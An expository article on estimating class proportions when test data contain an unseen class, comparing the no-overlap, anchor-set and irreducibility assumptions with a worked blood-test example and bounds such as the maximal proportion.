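# Estimating class proportions when test data contain unseen classes: no-overlap, anchor-set and irreducibility assumptions compared

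## Why class proportions cannot be recovered when a class is unseen

Class proportion estimation, also called class-prior estimation or mixture proportion estimation, means estimating what share of an unlabelled data set belongs to each of several classes. It is needed when a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, is applied to data with a different mix of classes from its training set. Well-tested methods exist for cases where every class in the new data also appeared in training. If the new data contain an unseen class, many different sets of proportions fit the data equally well, however much data there is, and only an assumption about the unseen class can single one out.

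*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) considers a system that recognises diseases from their clinical signs. The prevalence of each disease changes constantly, and statistical methods can detect and correct for this if nothing else changes. When a new disease arrives, as COVID-19 did, the system has no label for it and classifies the new patients under older diagnoses. In medical imaging, a confident wrong label like this can lead to misdiagnosis with severe consequences (*Beyond the Simplex*, 2026). The organisers of a chest X-ray competition recreated the problem by withholding the labels of six findings, including goiter and scoliosis, from the training data and then testing models on those six (*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, 2026). The competition scores how well models recognise the findings, but a hospital would also want to know how many of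 this month's patients have the new disease and how many have each of the old ones.

### The data and the two simpler problems inside them

The analyst has labelled examples of the known classes and a separate set of unlabelled test data. The class proportions in the labelled set carry no information about those in the test data, since whoever collected the labelled set may have gathered 400 examples of each class. The test data may hold the known classes in any proportions, plus a novel class that never appears with a label. If several new diseases appear at once, they all go into this one novel class. This is because nobody can tell the individual unseen classes apart inside the unlabelled mixture without additional structure (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning*).

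Class-conditional invariance links the labelled data to the test data by assuming that examples of each known class have the same distribution in both. For example, pneumonia may become rarer, but pneumonia patients still show the same mix of symptoms. Garg and colleagues use the term open set label shift for the setting where this assumption holds, but class shares may change and a novel class may appear. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that conditions that guarantee a unique answer under label shift no longer do so once the distributions within the known classes change.

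In symbols, let f be the density of the test data (the function that gives the relative probability of each input x), let h₁ to hₖ be the densities of the k known classes, and let q be the density of the novel class. If the known classes have shares π₁ to πₖ, which add up to s, then

f(x) = π₁h₁(x) + … + πₖhₖ(x) + (1 − s)q(x).

Unlimited test data would reveal f exactly, and unlimited labelled data would reveal every h. The shares and q remain unknown.

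When s = 1, there is no novel class, and the equation describes ordinary label shift. The term q drops out, leaving only the class shares unknown. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names two dominant approaches to estimating them. The first uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier mistakes each class for each other class. The analyst counts the labels the classifier assigns to the test data, then corrects the counts for its known error rates. The second, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the shares, uses it to compute class probabilities for every test example, averages those probabilities into a better guess, and repeats. Most current research on label shift refines these two approaches. The 2026 paper's method beat expectation-maximisation on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

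Set k = 1 instead, and the result is positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, with one known class and an unlabelled mixture. Write H for the distribution of the known class, G for the distribution of everything else in the test data, and κ∗ for the true share of the known class. The test distribution is then

F = κ∗H + (1 − κ∗)G.

With several known classes, the same equation holds for each, but G then contains the other known classes as well as the novel one.

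Bekker and Davis (2020), in their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give medical records as an example of PU data. The records list diagnosed diseases but usually leave out the ones a patient does not have, so a record without a diabetes diagnosis may belong to someone without diabetes or to one of the many people with undiagnosed diabetes. Suppose 5% of records carry the diagnosis. Then 10% of patients might have diabetes, with half the cases diagnosed, or 25% might have it, with a fifth diagnosed. Both possibilities produce the same 5%, and Bekker and Davis conclude that the share of positives is not identifiable from such data alone. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely among all explanations that satisfy the stated assumption.

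### Moving part of a known class into the novel one

The same trouble affects open set label shift in general, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, prove it with a short construction. Take the true explanation of the test data. Keep only a fraction ρ of each known class's share, with ρ anywhere between 0 and 1, and reassign the rest to the novel class. The known classes now have shares ρπ₁ to ρπₖ, and the novel class has grown from 1 − s to 1 − ρs. Its density has to absorb what it received:

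q′(x) = [(1 − ρ)(π₁h₁(x) + … + πₖhₖ(x)) + (1 − s)q(x)] / (1 − ρs).

This q′ is a valid density because it is never negative and sums to one. The known classes keep the densities learned from the labelled data, and the total f is unchanged. Each value of ρ gives a different explanation, so there are infinitely many. The transfer does not have to be proportional either. For example, an analyst could move half of one known class and leave the others alone.

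For example, suppose a blood test has three possible results, low, medium and high. Patients with the one known disease get these results with probabilities h = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and all other patients with probabilities g = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The true share of patients with the known disease is 0.4. Among 1,000 patients, the 400 with the known disease produce 200 low, 120 medium and 80 high results, and the other 600 produce 60, 180 and 360. The laboratory counts 260 low, 300 medium and 440 high results, so f = (0.26, 0.30, 0.44).

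If the share is instead 0.2, half of the known disease's patients move to the other group, whose distribution becomes g′ = (0.2h + 0.6g)/0.8 = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The 200 patients who remain have 100 low, 60 medium and 40 high results, and the other 800 have 160, 240 and 400. The totals are again 260, 300 and 440.

| Result | Known disease, h | Rest if the share is 0.4, g | Rest if the share is 0.2, g′ | Test data under either, f |
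|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

The problem has more unknowns than equations. The three test frequencies sum to one, so they give two independent equations for three unknowns, which are the share κ and two free numbers in g. A test with 100 possible results would not help, because it would give 99 equations for 100 unknowns. Under ordinary label shift, the analyst would know g from labelled examples, and the frequency of low results would be enough to determine κ: 0.26 = 0.5κ + 0.1(1 − κ) has the single solution κ = 0.4.

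More data do not help, because both explanations imply the same distribution of observable data. An estimator that converges to 0.4 when the truth is 0.4 also converges to 0.4 when the truth is 0.2. A better classifier does not help either, because its score is computed from x, so the test scores are a mixture that splits in the same two ways. The data do set an upper limit on the share, called the maximal proportion, because a larger share would force negative probabilities on g. They do not show where the share lies below that limit.

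### What follows from the shares, and what follows from wrong ones

If the class shares were known, nearly everything else could be computed. Garg and colleagues recover the novel class's density by subtracting each known class's density, multiplied by its share, from the test density and dividing the remainder by the novel class's share. In the example, (f − 0.4h)/0.6 gives g. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input belongs to each class, and picking the most probable class for each input gives the fewest errors.

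A wrong share also produces wrong class probabilities for individual inputs. With one known class, the probability that an input belongs to it is the share multiplied by the density ratio h(x)/f(x), so halving the share halves every such probability. At a share of 0.4, 200 of the 260 patients with a low result have the known disease, or 77%. At 0.2 the figure is 38%, and the more probable diagnosis for a low result changes from the known disease to the novel class. If the true share is 0.4, the best rule mislabels 260 of the 1,000 patients, while the rule based on 0.2 assigns everyone to the novel class and mislabels 400.

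Estimating a finished classifier's error on test data also requires the share of known classes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, used the subtraction to compute a classifier's expected loss on test data without labelled examples of the novel class. Shu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, extended the result to any loss function. The formula starts with the loss the classifier would incur if every test example were novel, then adds the share times the average difference, over known examples, between the loss under the true label and the loss under the label "novel". Labelled and unlabelled data provide every term except the share. In the blood test example, with one unit of loss per mistake, the formula gives an error of 26% for the rule "low means the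 known disease" whether the share is 0.4 or 0.2. For the rule "everyone is novel", the error equals the share, 40% or 20%. Which rule is better therefore depends on the share, which the data do not determine.

The harm done by a wrong share varies in practice. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2016) reports that more accurate shares usually meant fewer misclassifications of handwritten digits. In one exception, two estimators led to fewer errors than the true share, which may be because the share and the classifier were fitted to the same data. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the extra loss grows at most linearly with the largest error in the shares, but for losses between 0 and 1, their bound still allows an error of 0.1 to add as much as 0.4.

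*Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) bounds the error in a classifier's estimated false positive rate, the rate at which it mistakes other examples for the known class. The bound is |assumed share − true share| / (1 − assumed share), where "share" is the known class's proportion of the test data. Assuming a share of 0.2 when the true share is 0.4 gives a bound of 0.25. Assuming 0.9 when it is 0.8 is a smaller mistake but gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing. When the known class makes up nearly all of the test data, a small error in its assumed share can therefore cause a large error in the estimated rate.

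### Taking the shares as given

Some methods avoid this problem by treating the class shares as known. *PULasso* (2017), a method for selecting relevant variables in PU data with many features, takes the prevalence of the positive class as an input. Zheng and Raskutti (2023), in *High-dimensional Multi-class Classification with Presence-only Data*, do the same for several known classes. In their model, the share determines how likely an example of a class is to be labelled. With 400 labelled examples of a class, 1,200 unlabelled examples and a share of 0.2, the unlabelled data should contain another 240 examples of that class, so 400 out of 640 are labelled, or 62.5%. If the user enters 0.1 instead, the figure rises to 77%, and the fitted model underestimates how many unlabelled examples belong to the class.

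Liu and colleagues tested how wrong class shares affect accuracy. They simulated test data with three known classes, each making up 20%, and a novel class making up 40%. They gave Zheng and Raskutti's method either the correct share or half the correct share for two of the known classes, and each time varied the assumed novel share from 0.05 to 0.55. Accuracy was markedly better with the correct values for the known classes, and it rose and then fell as the assumed novel share increased. They conclude that misspecified shares can severely degrade classification. They were promoting a rival method that suited the simulated data, but that matters less here because this part of the test compares Zheng and Raskutti's method with itself under right and wrong inputs.

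Assuming values for the class proportions is reasonable when a separate survey or laboratory measurement supplies them. Such a measurement is unlikely to exist for a disease that nobody had seen a month ago.

### Assumptions about the novel class

Most other methods estimate the shares and restrict the novel class instead. This restriction is not always visible in the algorithm. According to *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025), some authors invoke it only afterwards, to guarantee that the estimate is well defined. A program may therefore return a precise-looking share even when the data violate the restriction.

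The strictest version is the no-overlap assumption, under which the known class and the rest of the test data never produce the same inputs. The anchor set assumption requires only some region where the known class has positive probability and everything else has none. Irreducibility is weaker still, requiring only that G cannot be written as a mixture that includes H. Where irreducibility fails, a few methods correct the estimate by regrouping examples or by using outside knowledge of how certain an input's class can ever be.

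Other assumptions restrict the form of the distributions and let the classes overlap. Liu and colleagues use a density ratio model, in which the ratio of any two class densities is the exponential of a linear function of chosen features. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) assume that two features are independent within a class. They give a statistical test of this assumption that needs only unlabelled data, but found no such test for irreducibility.

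## What the data determine without any assumption

Even with no assumption about the novel class, the data rule out some values for the known class's share. In the blood test example, 260 of the 1,000 test patients had a low result, and half of all patients with the known disease get one. If 600 of the test patients had the known disease, about 300 of them would have low results, so a share of 0.6 is too high. The low results allow a share of at most 0.52, because 520 patients with the known disease would account for all 260 of them.

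Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, gave this limit a general form. They worked with the smallest novel share that can explain the difference between the labelled and the test data. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, state the same limit from the side of the known class, as the maximal proportion of H in F:

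κ(F|H) = the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which F = κH + (1 − κ)G′ for some distribution G′.

Since G′ can be any distribution, κ(F|H) depends only on F and H, and unlimited data would reveal both.

### The lowest density ratio

The maximal proportion equals the lowest value of f(x)/h(x) among inputs the known class can produce. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) give a short two-step proof in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*.

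The first step shows that the share κ cannot exceed the lowest value of f(x)/h(x). If F = κH + (1 − κ)G′, then f(x) = κh(x) + (1 − κ)g′(x) at every input x. Since g′(x) is never negative, f(x) is at least κh(x), so κ is at most f(x)/h(x) wherever h(x) > 0.

The second step shows that the lowest ratio is itself a possible share. Call it κ₀ and subtract κ₀h from f. The remainder is never negative, because κ₀ is no larger than f/h anywhere, and it sums to 1 − κ₀. Dividing by 1 − κ₀ therefore gives a valid density for everything else in the test data:

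g₀(x) = [f(x) − κ₀h(x)] / (1 − κ₀).

(If κ₀ = 1, F and H are identical and nothing is left over.) Subtracting a smaller multiple of h also leaves a valid remainder, so every share from 0 to κ(F|H) fits the data. With continuous inputs, we disregard sets of inputs that have zero probability when finding the "lowest" ratio, and the ratio may approach that value without reaching it.

| Result | Known disease, h | Test data, f | Ratio, f/h | Rest if the share is 0.52 |
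|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.44 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

In the example, the lowest ratio is 0.52, so the known share can be anywhere from 0 to 0.52 and the novel share anywhere from 0.48 to 1. The true values, 0.4 and 0.6, are inside these ranges. If the known share is 0.52, then 520 patients have the known disease, with 260 low, 156 medium and 104 high results. The other 480 patients have no low results, 144 medium and 336 high.

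The same calculation works for any region S of inputs, where the known share is at most F(S)/H(S), the region's frequency in the test data divided by its frequency in the known class. A region's ratio is a weighted average of the ratios inside it, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. For example, low and medium results together give 0.56/0.80 = 0.70, a correct but looser limit. Regions are useful because counting the examples in one is far easier than estimating two densities at a single point.

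With several known classes, the formula limits each class's share separately, though the shares may be unable to reach their limits all at once.

### How far the limit lies above the true share

Replacing f in the ratio by κ∗h + (1 − κ∗)g gives

f(x)/h(x) = κ∗ + (1 − κ∗) g(x)/h(x).

The true share κ∗ is the same at every input, so the left side is lowest where g/h is lowest. The lowest value of g/h is, by the result above, the maximal proportion of H in G. This gives the formula

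κ(F|H) = κ∗ + (1 − κ∗)κ(G|H).

The limit therefore exceeds the true share by (1 − κ∗)κ(G|H). In the example, g/h is lowest for low results, at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the limit is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Under the rival explanation with a share of 0.2, the rest of the patients have low results with probability 0.2, so the lowest ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the limit is again 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. This is 0.12 too high under the first explanation and 0.32 too high under the second. The limit equals the true share when κ(G|H) = 0, which is the irreducibility assumption, or when the test data contain only the known class.

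Most existing estimators estimate κ(F|H) and report it as the class share, according to Zhu and colleagues. If the novel class contains some share of H, these estimators converge to a value that is too high, so collecting more data does not correct the error.

Zhu and colleagues also express the gap in terms of how certain an input's class can be. The probability that an input belongs to the known class, κ∗h(x)/f(x), is highest where f/h is lowest. Its highest value is therefore

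κ∗ / κ(F|H).

In the example this is 0.4/0.52, the 77% already found for patients with low results. The limit equals a true share above zero only if some inputs identify the known class with certainty or come arbitrarily close to it. If even the most typical-looking patient has a 10% chance of having something else, the true share is 90% of the limit.

### Reading the limit from an ROC curve

With images or long medical records, nobody can tabulate f and h. An analyst can instead train a classifier to tell labelled examples of the known class from test examples, and plot its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis shows the fraction of labelled examples that the classifier marks as test data, and the vertical axis shows the same fraction for test examples. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold on the classifier's score.

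The best possible classifier marks inputs in decreasing order of f/h. In the blood test example, it starts with high results, which takes the curve from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.44). Adding medium results takes it to (0.5, 0.74), and adding low results takes it to (1, 1). The slopes of the three segments are the three density ratios, 2.2, 1 and 0.52. Scott, in *Mixture Proportion Estimation*, states the general rule that the slope at any threshold equals the threshold, so the slope at the right-hand end of the curve is the lowest ratio, κ(F|H).

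A real classifier ranks inputs imperfectly, but the inputs it leaves unmarked still form a region, and every region gives a correct limit. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for any classifier. A poor classifier gives a loose limit, perhaps close to 1, but the limit still holds for the underlying distributions. Sampling error is a separate problem, because few examples remain unmarked near the right-hand end and the slope there is estimated from small counts. Moving further left gives larger counts but usually a higher ratio.

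### A limit from 1,000 examples of each kind

With finite samples, the limit needs a margin for sampling error. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 labelled examples of the known disease and 1,000 test patients, and chose the region "low result" before looking at the data. That region contains 500 of the labelled examples and 260 of the test patients.

Hoeffding's inequality supplies the margin. In a sample of n independent observations, the probability that the observed frequency exceeds the true one by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²), and the same bound applies to falling short. Setting this to 2.5% with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043. The true frequency of low results is then at most 0.303 in the test data and at least 0.457 in the known disease. Each statement fails with probability at most 2.5%, so both hold with at least 95% confidence, and the known share is at most

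0.303 / 0.457 ≈ 0.66.

The hospital can conclude, without knowing what the other conditions look like, that at least roughly a third of its patients have something other than the known disease. The margin is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible distribution. An ordinary normal approximation gives an upper limit of about 0.58 on the known disease's share. With 100,000 examples of each kind and the same frequencies, the Hoeffding limit falls to 0.53. Even larger samples would bring it towards 0.52, but never to the true share of 0.4.

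The analyst cannot simply try many regions and keep the lowest ratio, because some ratios will be low by luck. One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the candidates. With 100 candidates, this raises the margin to 0.064 and the limit for low results to 0.74. Blanchard and colleagues apply the same idea to families of classifiers, with a larger margin for a richer family. They also show that if the family grows at a suitable rate as data accumulate, the estimate converges to κ(F|H).

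A limit below 1 is also evidence that the test data contain something new. In the calculation above, the limit falls below 1 whenever the region's observed frequency is at least 0.086 lower in the test data than among the labelled examples. A novel class that makes up 5% of the test data can't change any region's true frequency by more than 0.05, so it would rarely be detected this way with 1,000 examples of each kind.

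All these limits rely on class-conditional invariance. If only 40% of current patients with the known disease get low results, the correct ratio is 0.26/0.40 = 0.65, so the limit of 0.52 computed from the old labelled data is too low and could exclude the true share.

### Counting known and novel examples in one test set

Newer methods use conformal p-values to bound the number of known or novel examples in a particular test set. The p-value of a test example is roughly the fraction of labelled known examples that look at least as unusual as it does. Test examples from the known class have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of that class. Novel examples can have any p-values.

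Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, use this to obtain an upper limit on the number of known examples. If r test examples belong to the known class, about r/2 of them should have p-values above 0.5 and about r/10 should have p-values above 0.9. When the test set has too few p-values above some threshold, r must be smaller. Simulation shows how large a shortfall chance alone could cause, and the limit is the largest r for which chance could explain the shortfall at every threshold. In the blood test example, the 260 patients with low results get p-values above 0.5 if the score treats low results as the most typical of the known disease and ties are broken at random. At most about 520 patients, plus a margin for chance, can then have the known disease. This is the density ratio calculation again, but the analyst no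 longer has to fix one threshold in advance. Song and colleagues used the limit to tighten their bounds on how many selected outliers are false alarms.

*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) computes a lower limit on the number of novel examples. In principle, the method takes every subset of the test set and tests the hypothesis that it contains no novel examples. If the largest subset for which the hypothesis is not rejected has 9,700 of 10,000 examples, at least 300 are novel. Testing every subset would take exponentially long, but shortcuts exist, and for one standard test the computing time grows only slightly faster than the size of the test set.

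They tried the method on particle collision data from the 2020 Large Hadron Collider Olympics, with test sets of 10,000 events. Its lower limits were much more informative than those obtained by counting the events that a standard procedure could individually identify as unusual. Blanchard and colleagues explained in 2010 why this is possible. A single novel example that falls among many known ones looks ordinary, but many such examples make the region more crowded than the known class alone could.

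### No useful limit in the other direction

None of these methods can set a lower limit above zero on the known share. A known share of zero always fits the data, because the novel class could have the same distribution as the whole test set. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that a lower limit on the novel share is effectively the best possible result without restricting the novel class.

They also prove the stronger result that, for continuous data, no method can give a useful lower limit on the known share that is valid for every distribution at a fixed sample size, even if irreducibility holds and the true share equals κ(F|H). This is because κ(F|H) can depend on a region too small to show up in the sample. For example, the test data might match the known class everywhere except in a region that contains one in a million known examples and no test examples. The ratio f/h is zero in that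 region, so κ(F|H) = 0 and the whole test set is novel. But a sample of 1,000 labelled examples has a 99.9% chance of including none from the region, in which case the data look just as they would if every test example belonged to the known class.

For the same reason, no estimator of κ(F|H) has a guaranteed rate of convergence over all distributions. An estimate may eventually converge, but without further assumptions nobody can say how many examples it needs. Finite sets of possible inputs, such as the three blood test results, are an exception, and for them a useful lower limit on κ(F|H) exists.

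### Why the data cannot confirm irreducibility or an anchor set

Irreducibility (κ(G|H) = 0) and the anchor set assumption (there is a region where H has positive probability and G has none) are both assumptions about G, which the analyst never observes separately. The data determine κ(F|H), but the formula κ(F|H) = κ∗ + (1 − κ∗)κ(G|H) is one equation with two unknowns, κ∗ and κ(G|H).

No data can contradict irreducibility either. Blanchard and colleagues prove that whenever F and H differ, exactly one explanation of the test data satisfies it, the one with the largest possible known share. Every explanation with a smaller share violates it. In the blood test example, a share of 0.52 leaves no low results for the other patients, so irreducibility holds and low results form an anchor set. A share of 0.4 leaves them 60 low results, so both assumptions fail. The laboratory's counts are the same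 in both cases. The data show whether irreducibility holds only when κ(F|H) = 0, because the known class must then be absent and irreducibility follows automatically.

Inside an anchor set g is zero, so f/h stays at its lowest value, κ∗, throughout the set. If the ratio keeps falling towards its limit without levelling off, unlimited data would rule out an anchor set. A finite sample can't do this, since the anchor set might be too small to contain any of the observed examples. A level stretch doesn't prove that an anchor set exists either, because the ratio for low results is 0.52 whether or not other patients can have them. To find out whether they can, the hospital would have to diagnose some of the patients with low results by another method, which means labelling some of the test data.

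Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*. They write that the known class and the unlabelled mixture determine at most the maximal proportion, and that an analyst cannot certify irreducibility from them without knowing the true share or the remaining distribution. They consider anchor sets even harder to certify, because a finite sample can hardly establish that a probability is exactly zero, especially with continuous inputs. Like Hirose and colleagues, they rely mainly on independence between features within a class, which an analyst can at least check on held-out data for any candidate class distribution their method produces.

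## The no-overlap assumption

Under the no-overlap assumption, no other class in the test data can produce an input that the known class can produce. Formally, H and G have disjoint supports, so g(x) = 0 wherever h(x) > 0, except on sets of inputs with zero probability. The test density is then f(x) = κ∗h(x) wherever h(x) > 0. The ratio f/h therefore equals the true share κ∗ at all of these inputs, and the analyst no longer has to search for its lowest value. Bekker and Davis rank this as the strongest of the usual assumptions. They also call it "separable classes", which is close to a name that other authors use for a condition on several known classes.

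The assumption is plausible when an input contains enough information to determine its class. A clear photograph usually shows whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the classes in most image data sets as separable. The assumption is much less plausible for symptoms or laboratory values, because different diseases can produce the same ones. In the blood test example, each of the three results occurs in both groups of patients.

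### Reading the share from a classifier

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, estimate the share with an ordinary classifier. The analyst pools n labelled examples of the known class with m unlabelled test examples and trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it learns the correct probabilities, its output at x is the probability that an example with this input is labelled:

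σ(x) = n h(x) / [n h(x) + m f(x)].

Under no overlap, f(x) = κ∗h(x) for every known example. The h(x) cancels, leaving

σ(x) = n / (n + mκ∗).

The output is therefore the same for every example of the known class. The pool contains n known examples with labels and about mκ∗ without, and since nothing distinguishes them, the classifier can only report the fraction that have labels. Call this constant a. Solving for the share gives

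κ∗ = (n/m) × (1 − a)/a.

With equal sample sizes and a share of 0.4, the output is 1/1.4 ≈ 0.714, and (1 − 0.714)/0.714 returns 0.4.

Elkan and Noto propose three ways to estimate a. The first averages the classifier's outputs over labelled examples held out of training. The second divides the sum of those outputs by the sum over all held-out examples, which gives almost the same answer. The third takes the highest output. They recommend the average because a maximum depends on one example, so it varies much more from sample to sample. All three need a calibrated classifier, one whose outputs are correct probabilities. Logistic regression is usually close to calibrated, while decision trees, naive Bayes and support vector machines need their outputs corrected after training.

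The formula above applies when the labelled and test examples come from separate samples, as in open set label shift. Elkan and Noto mainly consider a single data set in which a random fraction of the examples from the known class have labels. In that setting, the known class's share of the whole data set differs from its share of the unlabelled examples. For example, if 25% of all patients have diabetes and a fifth of those have a diagnosis, then 20/95, or 21%, of the patients without a diagnosis have diabetes. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that using the share of the whole data set in place of the share of the unlabelled examples biases the estimate of a classifier's error.

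Elkan and Noto write that the share can be estimated only in the single-sample design. But the estimate seems to depend on the no-overlap assumption rather than the design. The diabetes example in the first section used a single sample, and several values of the share were still possible. With no overlap, the share can be determined under either design.

### One classifier and an average

The method takes about as much computation as training one classifier, since the only other step is computing an average. Elkan and Noto compared their way of learning from unlabelled data with the best earlier one, a support vector machine that had to search for good settings. The earlier method trained 621 machines for each round of testing, compared with one or two for theirs. *PUATE* (2025), which estimates the effect of a treatment when the records identify only some of the people who received it, still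 presents the method as a representative choice and describes its computational demands as comparable to those of standard logistic regression.

Estimates that rely on the assumption can also be accurate. Elkan and Noto took 2,453 records from a database of transport proteins and 4,906 from a general protein database. Earlier manual work had found that 348 of the general records, or 7.1%, also described transport proteins. Their estimates of a were all within 0.15% of the correct value, 0.876, which puts the share of transport proteins among the general records between 7.0% and 7.2%. Transport proteins were easy to tell apart from the others, since a classifier trained with all the true labels classified 96% of the records correctly.

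### Where the derivation uses no overlap

Elkan and Noto do not list the no-overlap assumption, but one line of their proof that the average equals a depends on it. They write the classifier's output at a labelled example as a times the probability that an example with this input belongs to the known class, then set that probability to 1 because the example has a label. But the label establishes only that example's class. A labelled patient with a low blood result has the known disease, while other patients with the same result may not.

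*Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) restricts the theory to classes whose supports do not overlap. According to *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020), when the supports do overlap, the method underestimates a and therefore overestimates the share.

The blood test example shows by how much. With equal sample sizes, a perfectly calibrated classifier gives these outputs:

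| Result | Known disease, h | Test data, f | Classifier output, h/(h + f) | Share implied by this output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.658 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.313 | 2.20 |

The average output for patients with the known disease is 0.5 × 0.658 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.313 ≈ 0.541. The formula then gives a share of 0.459/0.541 ≈ 0.85. The true share is 0.40, and no share above 0.52 is consistent with the data.

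The maximum output, 0.658, gives a better estimate of the share, 0.52. The classifier's output is always highest where f/h is lowest, so in large samples this version estimates the maximal proportion κ(F|H), which equals the true share under much weaker assumptions than no overlap. Its weakness, which Elkan and Noto identified, is that a single noisy output can distort the estimate. If the classifier gives one patient an output of 0.9, the estimate drops to 0.11.

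### Why averaging pushes the estimate up

Since f/h = κ∗ + (1 − κ∗)g/h, overlap can raise the density ratio f/h above κ∗, but the ratio can never fall below κ∗. A higher ratio lowers the classifier's output, and a lower average output raises the estimated share. With nothing to offset this increase, overlap biases the estimate upward, and more data do not remove the bias.

The size of the error depends partly on the ratio of test examples to labelled ones. In the blood test example, the averaging estimator returns 0.76 when there are ten times as many test examples as labelled ones, and 0.97 when the ratio is reversed. If there were no overlap, the sample sizes would cancel out. An analyst could therefore discard most of the labelled examples, retrain and compare the two estimates. A clear change is a sign of overlap or of a badly calibrated classifier.

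### Matching the known class to the test data

du Plessis and Sugiyama (2014), in *Class Prior Estimation from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start from densities instead of a classifier. They multiply the known class's density by a candidate share θ and choose the θ that brings θh as close as possible to f. Since nothing in the fit represents the novel class, the name for this is partial matching. Their measure of distance is the Pearson divergence, half the average over the test data of (θh/f − 1)². Multiplying out the square gives

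½θ² ∫ h(x)²/f(x) dx − θ + ½,

which is smallest at

θ = 1 / ∫ h(x)²/f(x) dx.

The integral is the average of h/f over the known class. Under no overlap, h/f is 1/κ∗ everywhere in that class, so θ = κ∗.

Estimating two densities and dividing one by the other works badly with many features. du Plessis and Sugiyama avoid this by estimating the divergence directly. For any function r, the quantity

θ × (average of r over known examples) − (average of r + r²/2 over test examples)

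is at most the divergence, and it reaches the divergence when r = θh/f − 1. The analyst looks for the r that makes it largest. If r is a weighted sum of fixed functions, the best weights solve a set of linear equations. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) calls the solution compact but notes that it still requires a non-linear fitting step.

In the blood test example the integral is 0.25/0.26 + 0.09/0.30 + 0.04/0.44 ≈ 1.352, so θ ≈ 0.74, which is again above the limit of 0.52. At the true share of 0.4, the scaled density falls short of the observed counts by 60 low, 180 medium and 360 high results, which come from the other patients. Raising θ to 0.74 narrows the medium and high gaps but overshoots the low results, with 370 expected and 260 observed.

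θ equals the true share κ∗ divided by the average, over known examples, of κ∗h(x)/f(x), the probability that a test example with input x belongs to the known class. In the blood test example, the average is 0.54, so the estimate is 0.4/0.54 ≈ 0.74. If the probability is 1 for 95% of known examples and 0.5 for the other 5%, the average is 0.975 and a true share of 0.40 is estimated as 0.41, so a small overlap causes only a small error. The relative error is much larger for rare classes, because examples from other classes outnumber theirs wherever the two overlap. If only 4% of the test patients had the known disease, the same blood test would give an estimate of 0.40.

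du Plessis and Sugiyama also show that an existing method performs the same matching indirectly. The method is Elkan and Noto's, which matches the known class to the pooled data instead of the test data alone. In the example, matching to the pool of 2,000 patients gives a share of 0.923, or 1,847 patients with the known disease. Subtracting the 1,000 labelled ones leaves 847 of the 1,000 test patients, which is the 0.85 found above.

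*Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* proves that any overlap makes partial matching overestimate the true share, for the Pearson divergence and a wider family of distances. To correct this, it places an infinite penalty on any θ for which θh exceeds f somewhere. The penalty removes the systematic overestimation only if part of the known class is free of overlap, so Zhang and colleagues' statement that it does so is not true in general. In the blood test example, the penalty stops θ at 0.52, which is still 0.12 too high.

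### Richer features and memorised examples

Measuring more about each example can make the no-overlap assumption more credible. Suppose every patient takes a second blood test with the same probabilities as the first and independent of it within each group. The maximum-output estimate falls from 0.52 to 0.42, close to the true 0.40, while the averaging estimate falls only from 0.85 to 0.74. The averaging estimate improves less because it still includes the many patients whose pair of results is ambiguous. A genetic test that identified the disease with certainty would remove the overlap.

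A feature reduces overlap only if it carries information about the class. Recording each patient's temperature to ten decimal places would make every record unique, so no labelled record would match an unlabelled one, but the two distributions would overlap as much as before. Two photographs are also almost never identical, whether or not the distributions they come from overlap. The absence of shared inputs in a finite sample is therefore no evidence for the no-overlap assumption.

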